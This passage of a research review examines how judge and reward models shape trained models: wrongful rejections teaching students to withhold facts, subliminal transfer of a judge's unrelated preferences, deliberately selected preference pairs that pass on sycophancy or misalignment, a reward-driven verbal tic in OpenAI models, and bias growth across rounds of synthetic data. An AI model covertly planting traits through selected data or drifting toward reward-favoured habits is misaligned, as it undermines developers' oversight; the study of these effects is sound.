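Agrawal and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by approving bad answers than by rejecting good ones, because wrongful rejections only slow the search for a good answer. That is true of best-of-N sampling if the judge accepts at least some good answers. In Yue and Vance's experiment, however, the effect of wrongful approvals mostly stayed with the questions the student had trained on, while the effect of wrongful rejections spread to new questions when the rejections fell on a recognisable kind of question.

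Yue and Vance's judges knew most of the facts behind the correct answers they rejected, but not knowing a fact made them more likely to reject a correct answer. On one set of trivia questions, the strict Qwen judge could itself answer 93% to 96% of the questions on which it accepted a correct answer, but only 67% to 81% of those on which it rejected one. If a developer filtered virology, say, out of a judge's training data, the judge might therefore reject many correct answers about viruses. Its student could well recognise questions about viruses as a group, and might learn to say "I don't know" to all of them.

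This would depend on the task. The students could earn points for declining to answer, but this was worthwhile only if the judges were strict. In ordinary writing, a model can leave out one fact and still answer the question. Yue and Vance considered a second experiment with open-ended requests, but didn't train any models for it because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories.

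### Same rubric, different judges

For longer answers, the evidence comes from comparing models trained with different judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, which a judge used to give each answer a single score. The researchers kept the rubrics the same and changed only the judge.

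They then tested the policies on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The table covers four of the five judges. The answer lengths come from a smaller set of 1,000 questions with a limit on length.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | 1,610 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 3,016 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | 4,742 |
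| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 4,260 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | 3,869 |

The policies trained with the best and worst judges differed by 0.043, about as much as training with the worst judge had improved on no training. Of three judges compared in detail, DeepSeek produced the policy that was best at communication and emergency referrals, while GPT-4o mini's policy was better at expressing uncertainty. On a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's policy scored 34.5% and GPT-4o mini's scored 40.0%, although the two had almost tied on medicine.

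A detailed rubric therefore doesn't stop the judge from influencing the policy. But the HealthBench margins of error account only for the choice of test questions, so some of the differences could come from chance in training. GPT-4o mini also graded the benchmark, although a judge from another developer ranked the policies similarly.

Training with each of the four judges made answers longer, whereas the bonus in the wasp sting example favoured brevity. A preference for length might help a fact that the judge lacks stay in the answer, or it might fill the answer with something else. But developers often dislike long answers and may penalise them. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o mini, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314 on the smaller set. Such a penalty rewards brevity, and if a judge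 lacks a fact, it does not reward keeping it when the policy has to cut something.

### What combining judges can remove

Averaging the scores of several judges can reduce a slant that only some of them have. In the wasp sting example, adding a second judge that also lacks the fact but doesn't favour brevity would cut the abridged answer's lead from 0.1 to 0.05. At a β of 0.1, the policy would then omit the warning 62% of the time instead of 73%. If the second judge had the fact and scored the full answer 0.2 points higher, the full answer would lead by 0.05 on average. But if both judges lacked the fact and favoured brevity equally, the abridged answer's lead would stay at 0.1.

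In practice, averaging two judges' scores can produce a worse policy than using the better judge alone. When Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek, the policy scored 0.307, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 when each judge was used alone. The score rose to 0.347 when they also ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. Their best method combined DeepSeek with GPT-4o mini, gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident, and ignored strong disagreements. It reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

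The gain may be fragile. Liu and colleagues chose the disagreement cutoff using part of the same benchmark, and slightly different cutoffs did worse than no filter. On the science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

Filtering out answers that the judges disagree on is also risky when only one judge has a fact that the answer omits. If that judge scores the answer low enough, the filter drops it from training and the policy gets no penalty for the omission, whereas averaging would keep part of the low score's effect. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could discard cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. They also say that combining judges doesn't remove biases the judges share.

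In Yue and Vance's experiment, a majority vote of five judges did not remove a fault the judges shared. The panel was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when the researchers made it as strict as the single judges, its students still withheld 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

Training without the judge worked better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student, and if at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned points. Students trained this way did about as well on new questions as those trained with the real answer key, and withheld only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals. The method suits short factual questions, where it is easy to see whether two answers agree. Setting the threshold still requires some questions with known answers, and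 the method can't teach the student new facts.

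## Can a judge's scores carry a preference unrelated to what it is judging?

A judge's scores can carry a preference unrelated to the text it is scoring, but the effect is usually tiny and seems to require that the judge and student be almost the same model. In the largest experiment, a student's odds of naming one animal over another were typically about 7% higher when its judge favoured the first animal than when its judge favoured the second. No published study seems to have tested whether an omission can pass from judge to student this way.

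Using only a judge's scores is a harder test than the original owl experiment, in which the student copied numbers written by a teacher that preferred owls. A teacher chooses every digit, so a single list can hold hundreds of bits of information. When a model only judges, the student trains on lists it wrote itself, and the judge adds only a label or a number. The judge's preference can reach the student only if it affects which of those lists the judge rates higher.

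### Ranking lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student had no instructions about animals and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge had a system prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers calculated how likely the judge would have been to write each continuation itself, rather than having it write a verdict.

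That probability mostly reflects how ordinary a list is, since any copy of Qwen finds some lists more natural than others. To isolate the preference, they subtracted the score that the same model gave with a neutral prompt:

score = log P(list | animal prompt) − log P(list | neutral prompt)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that list A has a log-probability of −40.0 with the cat prompt and −40.3 with the neutral one, while list B has −35.0 and −34.9. B is far more likely with either prompt, but A scores higher (0.3 against −0.1) because the score measures how much the cat prompt raises a list's log-probability. For each sequence, the highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The paper calls this one bit per example, but picking the best and worst of five lists conveys about four bits, which is still very little compared with text.

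One student trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred list more likely relative to the rejected one. A second student trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so any consistent difference between the two must come from the labels. A control student trained on labels based on the neutral prompt alone.

The table shows how much more or less each student favoured the animal on multiple-choice questions, compared with the control, apparently in percentage points. The first column is for students trained on lists written by a teacher that loved the animal, as in the owl experiment.

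| Animal | Teacher's own lists | Judge's labels | Judge's labels, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.5 | +5.5 | −7.9 |
| Lion | +1.4 | +9.5 | −3.7 |
| Panda | +4.6 | +0.3 | −1.1 |

For cats and lions, the labels moved the student in the expected direction, and swapping them moved it the other way. For pandas, the labels had very little effect. Magistrali and colleagues conclude that the labels had a larger overall effect than the teacher's text for both cats and lions. For cats, this conclusion depends on measuring the labels' effect as the full distance between the normal and swapped students, but the text's effect as the distance between one student and its control. When both effects are measured against the control, the text had slightly more effect than the labels.

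They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred lists, which produced much smaller differences. They then had the trained students write new lists for the judge to rank, and trained the students again. The next table gives the distance between the normal and swapped students after each round.

| Animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
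| Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract states that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but they did so only with fine-tuning. With DPO, the effect shrank for all three animals. Even with fine-tuning, the normal cat student's preference for cats was no stronger after the second round than after the first. The gap between the two students grew because the swapped student's preference for cats weakened.

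These figures are tentative because the researchers appear to have trained only one student per condition. The margins of error cover variation across the 50 wordings of the question, but not chance differences between training runs.

### Scores in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same idea with many more runs and a more common training method, GRPO. This method standardises each answer's score within a group of answers to the same prompt, and they used groups of eight.

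The students were a Llama model with about one billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. They wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.41. A list that broke the rules, for example by containing either animal's name, got the lowest score in its group. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, either given a prompt about loving an animal or fine-tuned to prefer one. It again scored each list by the probability that it would have written that list itself.

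This time nobody subtracted a neutral judge's score. Only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' effect depended on which animal they preferred. The rest was common to all the judges, and it pushed students towards typical, well-formatted lists. This general push can change a student's taste in animals by accident, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started with the same weights and prompts, but their judges preferred different animals. The measure of transfer was

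S = ½ (ΔB₁ − ΔB₂)

where B is the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 questions about the student's favourite, and ΔB₁ and ΔB₂ are the changes in B under the two judges.

In one experiment, Llama students wrote invented words for judges fine-tuned to prefer otters or beavers. In the first eight pairs, B fell by an average of 0.096 under the otter judge and 0.139 under the beaver judge. On average, students under both judges moved towards beavers, but those under the otter judge moved less, so S was about +0.02. Without the pairing, the otter judge would have appeared to reduce its students' preference for otters.

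The 48 experiments covered every combination of two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two experiments because fewer than half of the untrained student's lists followed the rules. They ran each of the others with 8 to 28 pairs of students. They established transfer in 17 experiments at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in twenty of these positive results could be expected to be false. One more just missed that threshold, at 5.6%. In all 18, the student moved in its judge's direction. Six of the 18 used only numbers, which rules out hints in the spelling for those six.

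In one of the 18 results, some lists did contain a hint. Early in training, Qwen students wrote words such as "squishy" and "gooey" under both the warbler judge and the slug judge, but more often under the slug judge. The other 17 results held up without this one.

A further test shows that the judges' preferences caused the transfer. In two experiments, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and trained the students on the average. This removed only the difference between the judges' scores. The students changed about as much as before, but S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one experiment and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. When Kim and Choi instead replaced the scores with ranks from first to eighth, they detected no change in transfer, so the order in which a judge ranks the lists is enough to carry its preference.

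### Four places where transfer can fail

Kim and Choi explain their results as a chain of four stages, which the otter and beaver experiment illustrates.

In emission, the judge's preference affects its scores. The otter judge gave slightly higher scores than the beaver judge to invented words containing the letters of "otter". With number lists, the judges differed in whether they gave higher scores to larger or smaller numbers, but this difference was unrelated to the size of the animal.

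In absorption, the lists that the judge favours have to be ones that push this particular student towards the animal. For the first training step, the researchers derive

ΔS ≈ η Σ d(c) · k(c)

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the student's lists. For each list c, d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores, and k(c) is how much more likely the list becomes when the student's weights move towards the first animal. The sum is positive if the otter judge tends to favour lists that are linked to otters inside the student. It was positive here. When the researchers changed a letter found in neither name to one found only in "otter", both d and k tended to rise.

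In the third stage, transfer, these small pushes add up over the 80 training steps. Transfer can fail because the student's lists change as it learns, so a judge that at first pushed it towards otters may later push it away. In this experiment the preference built up, and S was positive in 15 of 16 pairs.

The last stage is behaviour, and the otter preference did not reach it. When the students had to choose between otters and beavers, their choices hardly differed. One reason this can happen is that the form of a word a model uses in its answer may not be the form whose probability has changed. In another experiment, sloths became more probable relative to lemurs in the sentences used to measure S, but the capitalised form "Sloth", with which a student would begin a direct answer, did not.

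The chain is better at explaining results than at predicting them. Absorption measured before training correlated moderately with later transfer (0.49 across 35 experiments). But a rule that used absorption to predict which experiments would show established transfer was right 57% of the time, while always predicting "no transfer" would have been right 61% of the time. A developer could use these measurements to look for warning signs in a judge, but not to rule out transfer.

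### How small the effect is

S averaged 0.035 across the 18 established results, which means the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the paired students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student were equally likely to name a warbler or a slug, the other would name the warbler about 51.7% of the time. The effect was far stronger in the original owl experiment, where most of the students' answers named the teacher's favourite.

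Such a shift rarely shows up in what the student writes. The researchers sampled answers in twelve experiments, and the choice of animal moved towards the judge's favourite in two, by about half a percentage point in one and just under one point in the other. Neither change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The true effect on the weights may be somewhat larger. The students ran at reduced numerical precision, which hides small changes, and in eight experiments S was 1.3 to 5 times higher at full precision. But longer training doesn't necessarily increase the effect. In one experiment run for twice as long, S peaked at 0.100 around step 48 and fell to 0.018 by step 160.

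The effect seems to be weak because a score conveys so little, not because the student writes its own text. Tang and colleagues also had students write their own number lists, but trained them to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. After about 5,000 lists, the students' probability of naming the teacher's animal had risen by a median of 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. Kim and Choi's students wrote about 20,000 lists each.

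Penalizing a student for moving away from the reference model doesn't reliably stop it from picking up an unrelated preference. Kim and Choi used such a penalty throughout, and one group of Qwen students showed some transfer although they had barely moved from where they started. In a related setting, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used DPO to train students on ordinary preference pairs selected using a model told to love owls. The students hardly acquired the love of owls when the penalty weight β was 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer. This is surprising, because for a given reward the best policy moves less when β is higher. Feng and colleagues suggest that a penalty favours simple changes to the model, and that a general fondness for owls may be a simpler way to fit the data than learning each pair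 separately.

### Judges from other model families

Transfer largely disappeared when the judge was a different model from the one being trained. Kim and Choi repeated the 46 experiments with Qwen judging Llama and Llama judging Qwen, and established transfer in none of them. Average S fell from 0.016 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The new judges' preferences still affected their scores in 45 of the 46, so transfer failed at the absorption stage. Most of the lists that a Qwen judge favours because of its preference for otters are not linked to otters inside Llama.

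Using a judge from the student's own family wasn't enough for transfer either. In eight of the successful experiments, the researchers replaced the judge with a model of about eight billion parameters, once from the student's family and once from the other. None of the 16 combinations produced established transfer. This is good news for developers who use a large model to judge a small one. However, each combination had only eight pairs of students, so a weak effect could have gone undetected.

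The protection may not extend to meaningful text. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) scored each pair in existing preference datasets much as Magistrali and colleagues did, by how far a system prompt shifted a model towards the preferred answer. They kept only the highest-scoring pairs. Students trained on these pairs took on the behaviour described in the prompt, and this worked across model families. In one case, students answered in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish.

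Their explanation is that almost any answer has a slight positive or negative association with a given behaviour. One such association has no effect, but thousands in the same direction add up. They point in the same direction because the pairs are selected, and the selection can be severe. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to pass on sycophancy or misalignment. An ordinary judge labels every pair it receives, and its labels mostly reflect the quality of the answers. These results are therefore better evidence that someone could pass on a preference deliberately than that a judge does so by accident.

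### Judges that like rudeness

Kim and Choi also tested traits that developers have more reason to worry about. They told judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and paired each with a judge told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. They ran twelve experiments, each with 40 pairs of students.

By the end of training, six showed an established effect on how the students described their own manner. In four, the student moved towards its judge's trait. In the other two, it moved away, so that students of the rudeness-loving judge described themselves as less rude than students of the politeness-loving judge did. The clearest result came from Qwen students writing invented words, whose self-descriptions became harsher under the harshness-loving judge.

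The researchers call this a safety risk, but the changes in behaviour were slight. They inferred the students' choices from the probabilities the students gave to different answers when asked, for example, whether they were harsh or gentle. Those choices shifted towards the judge's trait by about one percentage point at most. The researchers didn't measure whether the students were ruder to users.

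### Judges that give a verdict

Both main studies scored each list by the probability the judge assigned to it. Developers more often ask a judge to write a grade or pick the better of two answers, which seems to carry much less of any unrelated preference.

Magistrali and colleagues tried a version of it. They showed the judge two lists and asked which better reflected its inner preferences, then asked again with the lists in the opposite order. They trained a student on these choices with DPO and compared it with one trained on swapped labels. The next table shows how often the first student favoured the animal more than the second did, with 50% meaning no difference.

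| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to love the animal | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned to prefer it | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned and told | 2% | 84% | 62% |

When the judge's preference came only from a prompt, the students moved the wrong way for all three animals. The fine-tuned judges did better with lions and pandas, but not with cats. With so few training runs, a weak signal is hard to distinguish from chance. A judge may choose almost arbitrarily between two meaningless lists, even if its token probabilities still slightly reflect a preference.

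Neither study tested a reward model trained on human preferences. Like the judges in these experiments, such a model returns a number instead of a written verdict, but its number isn't the probability of the text. The students were also small, and none were performing a useful task. In real training, differences in answer quality would probably account for most of the score. That wouldn't necessarily eliminate the effect of a hidden preference, since the effect Kim and Choi found persisted despite a much larger shared signal, but its size in practice is unknown.

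### Judges that avoid a subject

A deliberate knowledge gap might also slightly change how a judge scores unrelated text. As with transfer through text, this is mainly a concern for gaps a developer creates after pretraining, because the judge and an unfiltered student are likely to be closely related only in that case.

Even between related models, it isn't clear that a judge told to avoid a topic would train the student to avoid it. Kim and Choi changed some judges' prompts from "You love" an animal to "You hate" it, and the judges mostly still favoured the same numbers. In six experiments, the student moved towards the named animal in five when the prompt said the judge loved it, in three when it said the judge hated it, and in two when it said only that the judge had read about it. When two judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked, their scores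 differed much less. The judge's scores largely reflected which animal the prompt named, so telling a judge never to mention virology could backfire, just as it could with a teacher.

A judge fine-tuned to avoid the subject might not pass the avoidance on. Kim and Choi fine-tuned some judges on comparisons that always named both animals. These judges learned the intended preference, but their students showed no sign of moving towards it.

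An omission of this size would also be very hard to detect. Suppose a student warns about throat swelling in 10% of its answers about wasp stings, and a judge's influence divides the odds of that warning by 1.07. The rate would fall to about 9.4%. Reliably telling the two rates apart would take roughly 40,000 answers from each model, before allowing for differences between training runs.

If a developer's judge avoids a subject, its verdicts on answers about that subject are the more pressing concern, because Yue and Vance found that a few wrongful rejections can teach a student to withhold information.

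## Do gaps and slants grow when each model helps train the next?

A slant can grow when each model helps train the next. The best-known example is OpenAI's models mentioning goblins more and more often in their answers. In experiments, slants have also levelled off, shrunk or reversed. Nobody seems to have followed a deliberate knowledge gap through several rounds of training. The closest evidence is that models trained repeatedly on model-written text tend to lose rare content.

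OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the habit to GPT-5.1. After that model launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI checked because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked it to include those words. The figures didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the likely cause only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had become much stronger.

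ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, with a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so they averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses. The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. The company compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing either word higher.

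OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit also got into later training data. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore gave its coding agent, Codex, an instruction not to mention them.

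OpenAI's measurements showed that the reward favored mentions of creatures, that these mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy personality's prompt, and that the fine-tuning data contained them. OpenAI inferred that the reward caused the rise, that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to other answers, and that reusing the model's outputs strengthened it. To test these inferences, it would have needed to train one model without the reward and another without the creature examples, and it reports neither. Goblin mentions dropped when OpenAI retired the personality, but that drop shows the effect of removing the prompt and doesn't test the effect of the training.

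The explanation is still plausible. If training had made the model more likely overall to use the word "goblin", mentions would rise by the same proportion with and without the prompt.

### A gap between men and women

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran the kind of control that the goblin case lacks. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies as training data, and they repeated this for five rounds.

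In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after reading three real ones. In each version, one model continued training from round to round, while another began each round from the same starting model and trained only on the newest biographies. A control model trained repeatedly on the human biographies.

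To measure bias, the researchers gave each model people's biographies and asked it to choose between each person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each of 28 professions, they took the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then combined these differences into a typical gap in percentage points. All the models started with a gap of 13.2 points and scored 42.1% on the broad MMLU exam.

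| Training | Gap one round later | Gap after last round | MMLU after last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text (control) | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Seeded, continued | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot, continued | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, restarted | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

One round of synthetic text widened the gap in all four cases, while MMLU scores barely changed. This supports the researchers' claim that bias can grow before general ability falls. The later fall in MMLU is weaker evidence about the effect of synthetic text, because the control's score fell too.

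Much of the increase came in the first round, and the gap then moved up and down, which looks less like steady growth than the term "fairness collapse" suggests. In the seeded, restarted case, the gap fell to 14.2 points in the third round before rising again. In the few-shot, continued case, it peaked at 18.8 points in the second round, then shrank almost to its starting size as the model's MMLU score fell to chance.

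Individual professions varied even more. In the seeded, continued case, the model was better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and this gap grew from 9 points to 43. In the seeded, restarted case, the gap was 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points in successive rounds. A developer who checked one profession after one round could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

### Human text in every round

Bias also grew in an experiment that added new human text each time. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of biographies written by people and biographies the model had written, which made up 5% to 50% of the mixture. Adding the model's own text made it better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also raised the salaries the model suggested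 for both male and female job candidates, but more for men.

Most of the prompts for these synthetic biographies introduced details such as gender or culture. For a test over several rounds, Li and colleagues instead used a neutral prompt, asking only for a biography of someone in a given profession, and made half the training text synthetic. The suggested salaries rose for men and fell for women from round to round. Accuracy eventually fell for both.

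This was hard to predict from the synthetic text. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, yet training on its text made it worse at recognising women's professions. An auditor who only counted how often each group appeared might have predicted the opposite.

The direction also depended on the model. Four Qwen models shifted the same way as Llama, but training on synthetic text made GPT-4o mini suggest higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. A DeepSeek model also raised its figures more for women. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o mini's earlier training in fairness had made it lean towards women, and that the synthetic text strengthened this. If so, "amplification" means moving further in the direction the model already leans, which isn't always the direction of society's bias.

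### Slants that level off or reverse

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern with Google's Gemma-2-2b-it. The researchers started with sets of 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, chosen to have low, medium or high gender bias. The model wrote five new instructions from each one, then five from each of those, and so on for three generations.

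The researchers measured bias in two ways. The first was the share of instructions whose meaning, as represented by another model, was clearly closer to typically male or typically female examples. The second was how often a gendered pronoun appeared with a stereotypical job.

| Starting bias | By meaning, start | By meaning, third generation | By pronouns, start | By pronouns, third generation |
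|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that bias moves towards a level determined by the model, about 0.11 to 0.13 on the measure of meaning. The low and medium sets fit this, but the high set was still at 0.203 when the experiment ended. On the pronoun measure, bias rose in two of the three sets.

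They also never retrained the model, so it makes sense that its habits gradually replaced those in the starting instructions. Retraining could change the model's habits and therefore the level at which bias settles. But bias can also grow without retraining. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini increasingly overrated their own answers over ten rounds of revising them.

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) retrained models over 20 generations and found that the outcome depended on the human text they started with. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh small model, chosen from four families, on a sample from a growing pool of text. They then added the model's outputs and some new human text to the pool. In one experiment, the human text was tweets by US senators, in five mixtures from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing.

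Strong slants in either direction shrank. A moderate left-wing slant grew, and a moderate right-wing slant turned into a left-wing one. The share of extreme tweets fell and the share of neutral ones rose. A language model judged how political each tweet was, so its own slant could have affected the results.

The designs differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model in each round | Text used | Result |
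|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | Continued or restarted | Newest synthetic text only | Gap between men and women widened, then fluctuated |
| Li and colleagues | Repeatedly fine-tuned | Half human, half synthetic | Salary gap widened |
| Kattamuri and colleagues | Never retrained | Its previous outputs, as prompts | Bias moved towards one level on one measure, but often rose on the other |
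| Kovač and colleagues | Fresh, from varying families | Accumulated human and synthetic text | Political slant shrank, grew or reversed |

Proskurina and colleagues are the only ones here who directly tested whether a slant grows faster when the same model continues training, and their results were mixed. Continuing, which carries over the weights from earlier rounds, produced a larger final gap than restarting when the text was seeded, but a smaller one when it was few-shot. In Kovač and colleagues' experiment, a moderate slant grew even though text accumulated, which should slow any change because older text stays in the mixture. The Gemma results show that the choice of measure can matter as much as the design.

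Loops with several models may be even harder to predict. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which people selected the outputs they liked and models then trained on one another's selected outputs. The interactions between the models could strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of the selection.

### How rare content disappears

The closest evidence on omissions comes from research on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose rare content and become less varied. Ilia Shumailov and others made the idea widely known with a 2024 paper in Nature, in which they trained each model on text from the previous one.

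Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose one in 1,000 biology lessons mentions a certain enzyme, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 1,000 lessons for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the enzyme. A successor trained only on those lessons would never learn of it, and neither would any later model in the chain. A fact that appears in half the lessons has almost no chance of being lost this way.

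With 10,000 lessons, the chance of losing the enzyme in one round falls to about one in 22,000. Similarly, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that forgetting takes a long time when each round uses many samples, at least for simple probability distributions. But rarer facts are still at risk of being lost. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes theoretical work in which the rarest content disappears, rather than all content becoming slightly less common. It also notes that language models' fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in these loops.

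A model can collapse without making mistakes. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) used logical expressions, which a program can check. The models' outputs remained correct but became less varied. Biology lessons could similarly stay accurate while covering fewer topics, and an auditor who checked only for errors would miss the change.

Later researchers questioned whether collapse was likely in practice. The original experiments replaced the training data in each round, but developers usually keep their old data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes work in which training on the original data together with all earlier synthetic data prevented collapse. But Briesch and colleagues found that fresh data only slowed the loss of variety. Using ordinary tweets, Kovač and colleagues found almost no loss of quality or variety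 when one-sixteenth of the newly added text was synthetic. The loss grew as that share rose to about half, then levelled off.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the point where a model has only one possible next token. A model could lose all its knowledge of a branch of virology while still far from that point.

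Collapse differs from a deliberate gap because it makes rare facts disappear by chance. But it could widen a deliberate gap if a developer's filter removes most mentions of a subject, since the rest may be rare enough to disappear by chance in later rounds.

The loss may also stay within one kind of text. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs together, only 3 of the 21 statistically significant relationships linked the properties of one source to changes in text written in the style of another. A loop that narrowed a model's biology lessons might therefore leave other kinds of writing largely unchanged.

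### How a small push compounds

Selection can remove common content too, because it pushes in the same direction every round. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a model produces several candidates, someone picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. If there are many candidates and the chance of picking x is proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the reward, then

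p_next(x) = p(x) · exp( r(x) ) / Z

Here p is the current model's probability, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) again. After t rounds, the result matches the best policy from one round of reinforcement learning with penalty strength β = 1/t, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

In the wasp sting example, a 0.1-point bonus for brevity at a β of 0.1 multiplied the odds of omitting the warning by e, or about 2.72. If each trained policy becomes the reference model for the next round and the judge stays the same, odds of omission that start even rise to 2.72, 7.39 and 20.1 after one, two and three rounds. The first row of the table shows these odds as percentages. The other rows apply the same preference in Ferbach and colleagues' loop, with a restraint added.

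| Conditions | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pulls it back | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Only two candidates to choose from | 50% | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| Half of each round's text has the original omission rate | 50% | 62% | 66% | 67% |

With only two candidates, the omission still spreads, but more slowly. If half the text keeps the original omission rate, the overall rate levels off at about 67%. A rare omission takes longer to become noticeable. If 1% of answers omit the warning at first and nothing counteracts the increase, the rate reaches only 7% after two rounds but 60% after five.

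These figures assume that every round has its full theoretical effect, which often doesn't happen in real training. For example, Magistrali and colleagues found that a second round of preference training weakened the animal preferences their judge passed on.

Ferbach and colleagues also showed that selection can unintentionally remove content. They trained an image generator on its own pictures of animals and vehicles, choosing those that a classifier could identify most confidently. This rule didn't favour any category, but over ten rounds some categories became much more common than others. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly balanced. By analogy, a judge that gives higher scores to answers it can assess confidently might gradually push out subjects where its knowledge is limited.

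### What pulls a model back

The table suggests that text from outside the loop is the most dependable restraint, but its effect depends on what it contains. In Li and colleagues' repeated rounds, the salary gap grew even though half of the text was human. Outside text can restore a missing fact only if it mentions that fact. If a developer filters the same branch of virology out of every new batch of human text, adding more of that text won't restore the subject.

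A penalty for moving away from the reference model also helps if the reference stays the same. In theory, repeating the training in the wasp sting example can't push the omission rate above 73% if the developer always measures distance from the original model. The penalty limits the change in each round, but not the total change, when each newly trained model becomes the next reference.

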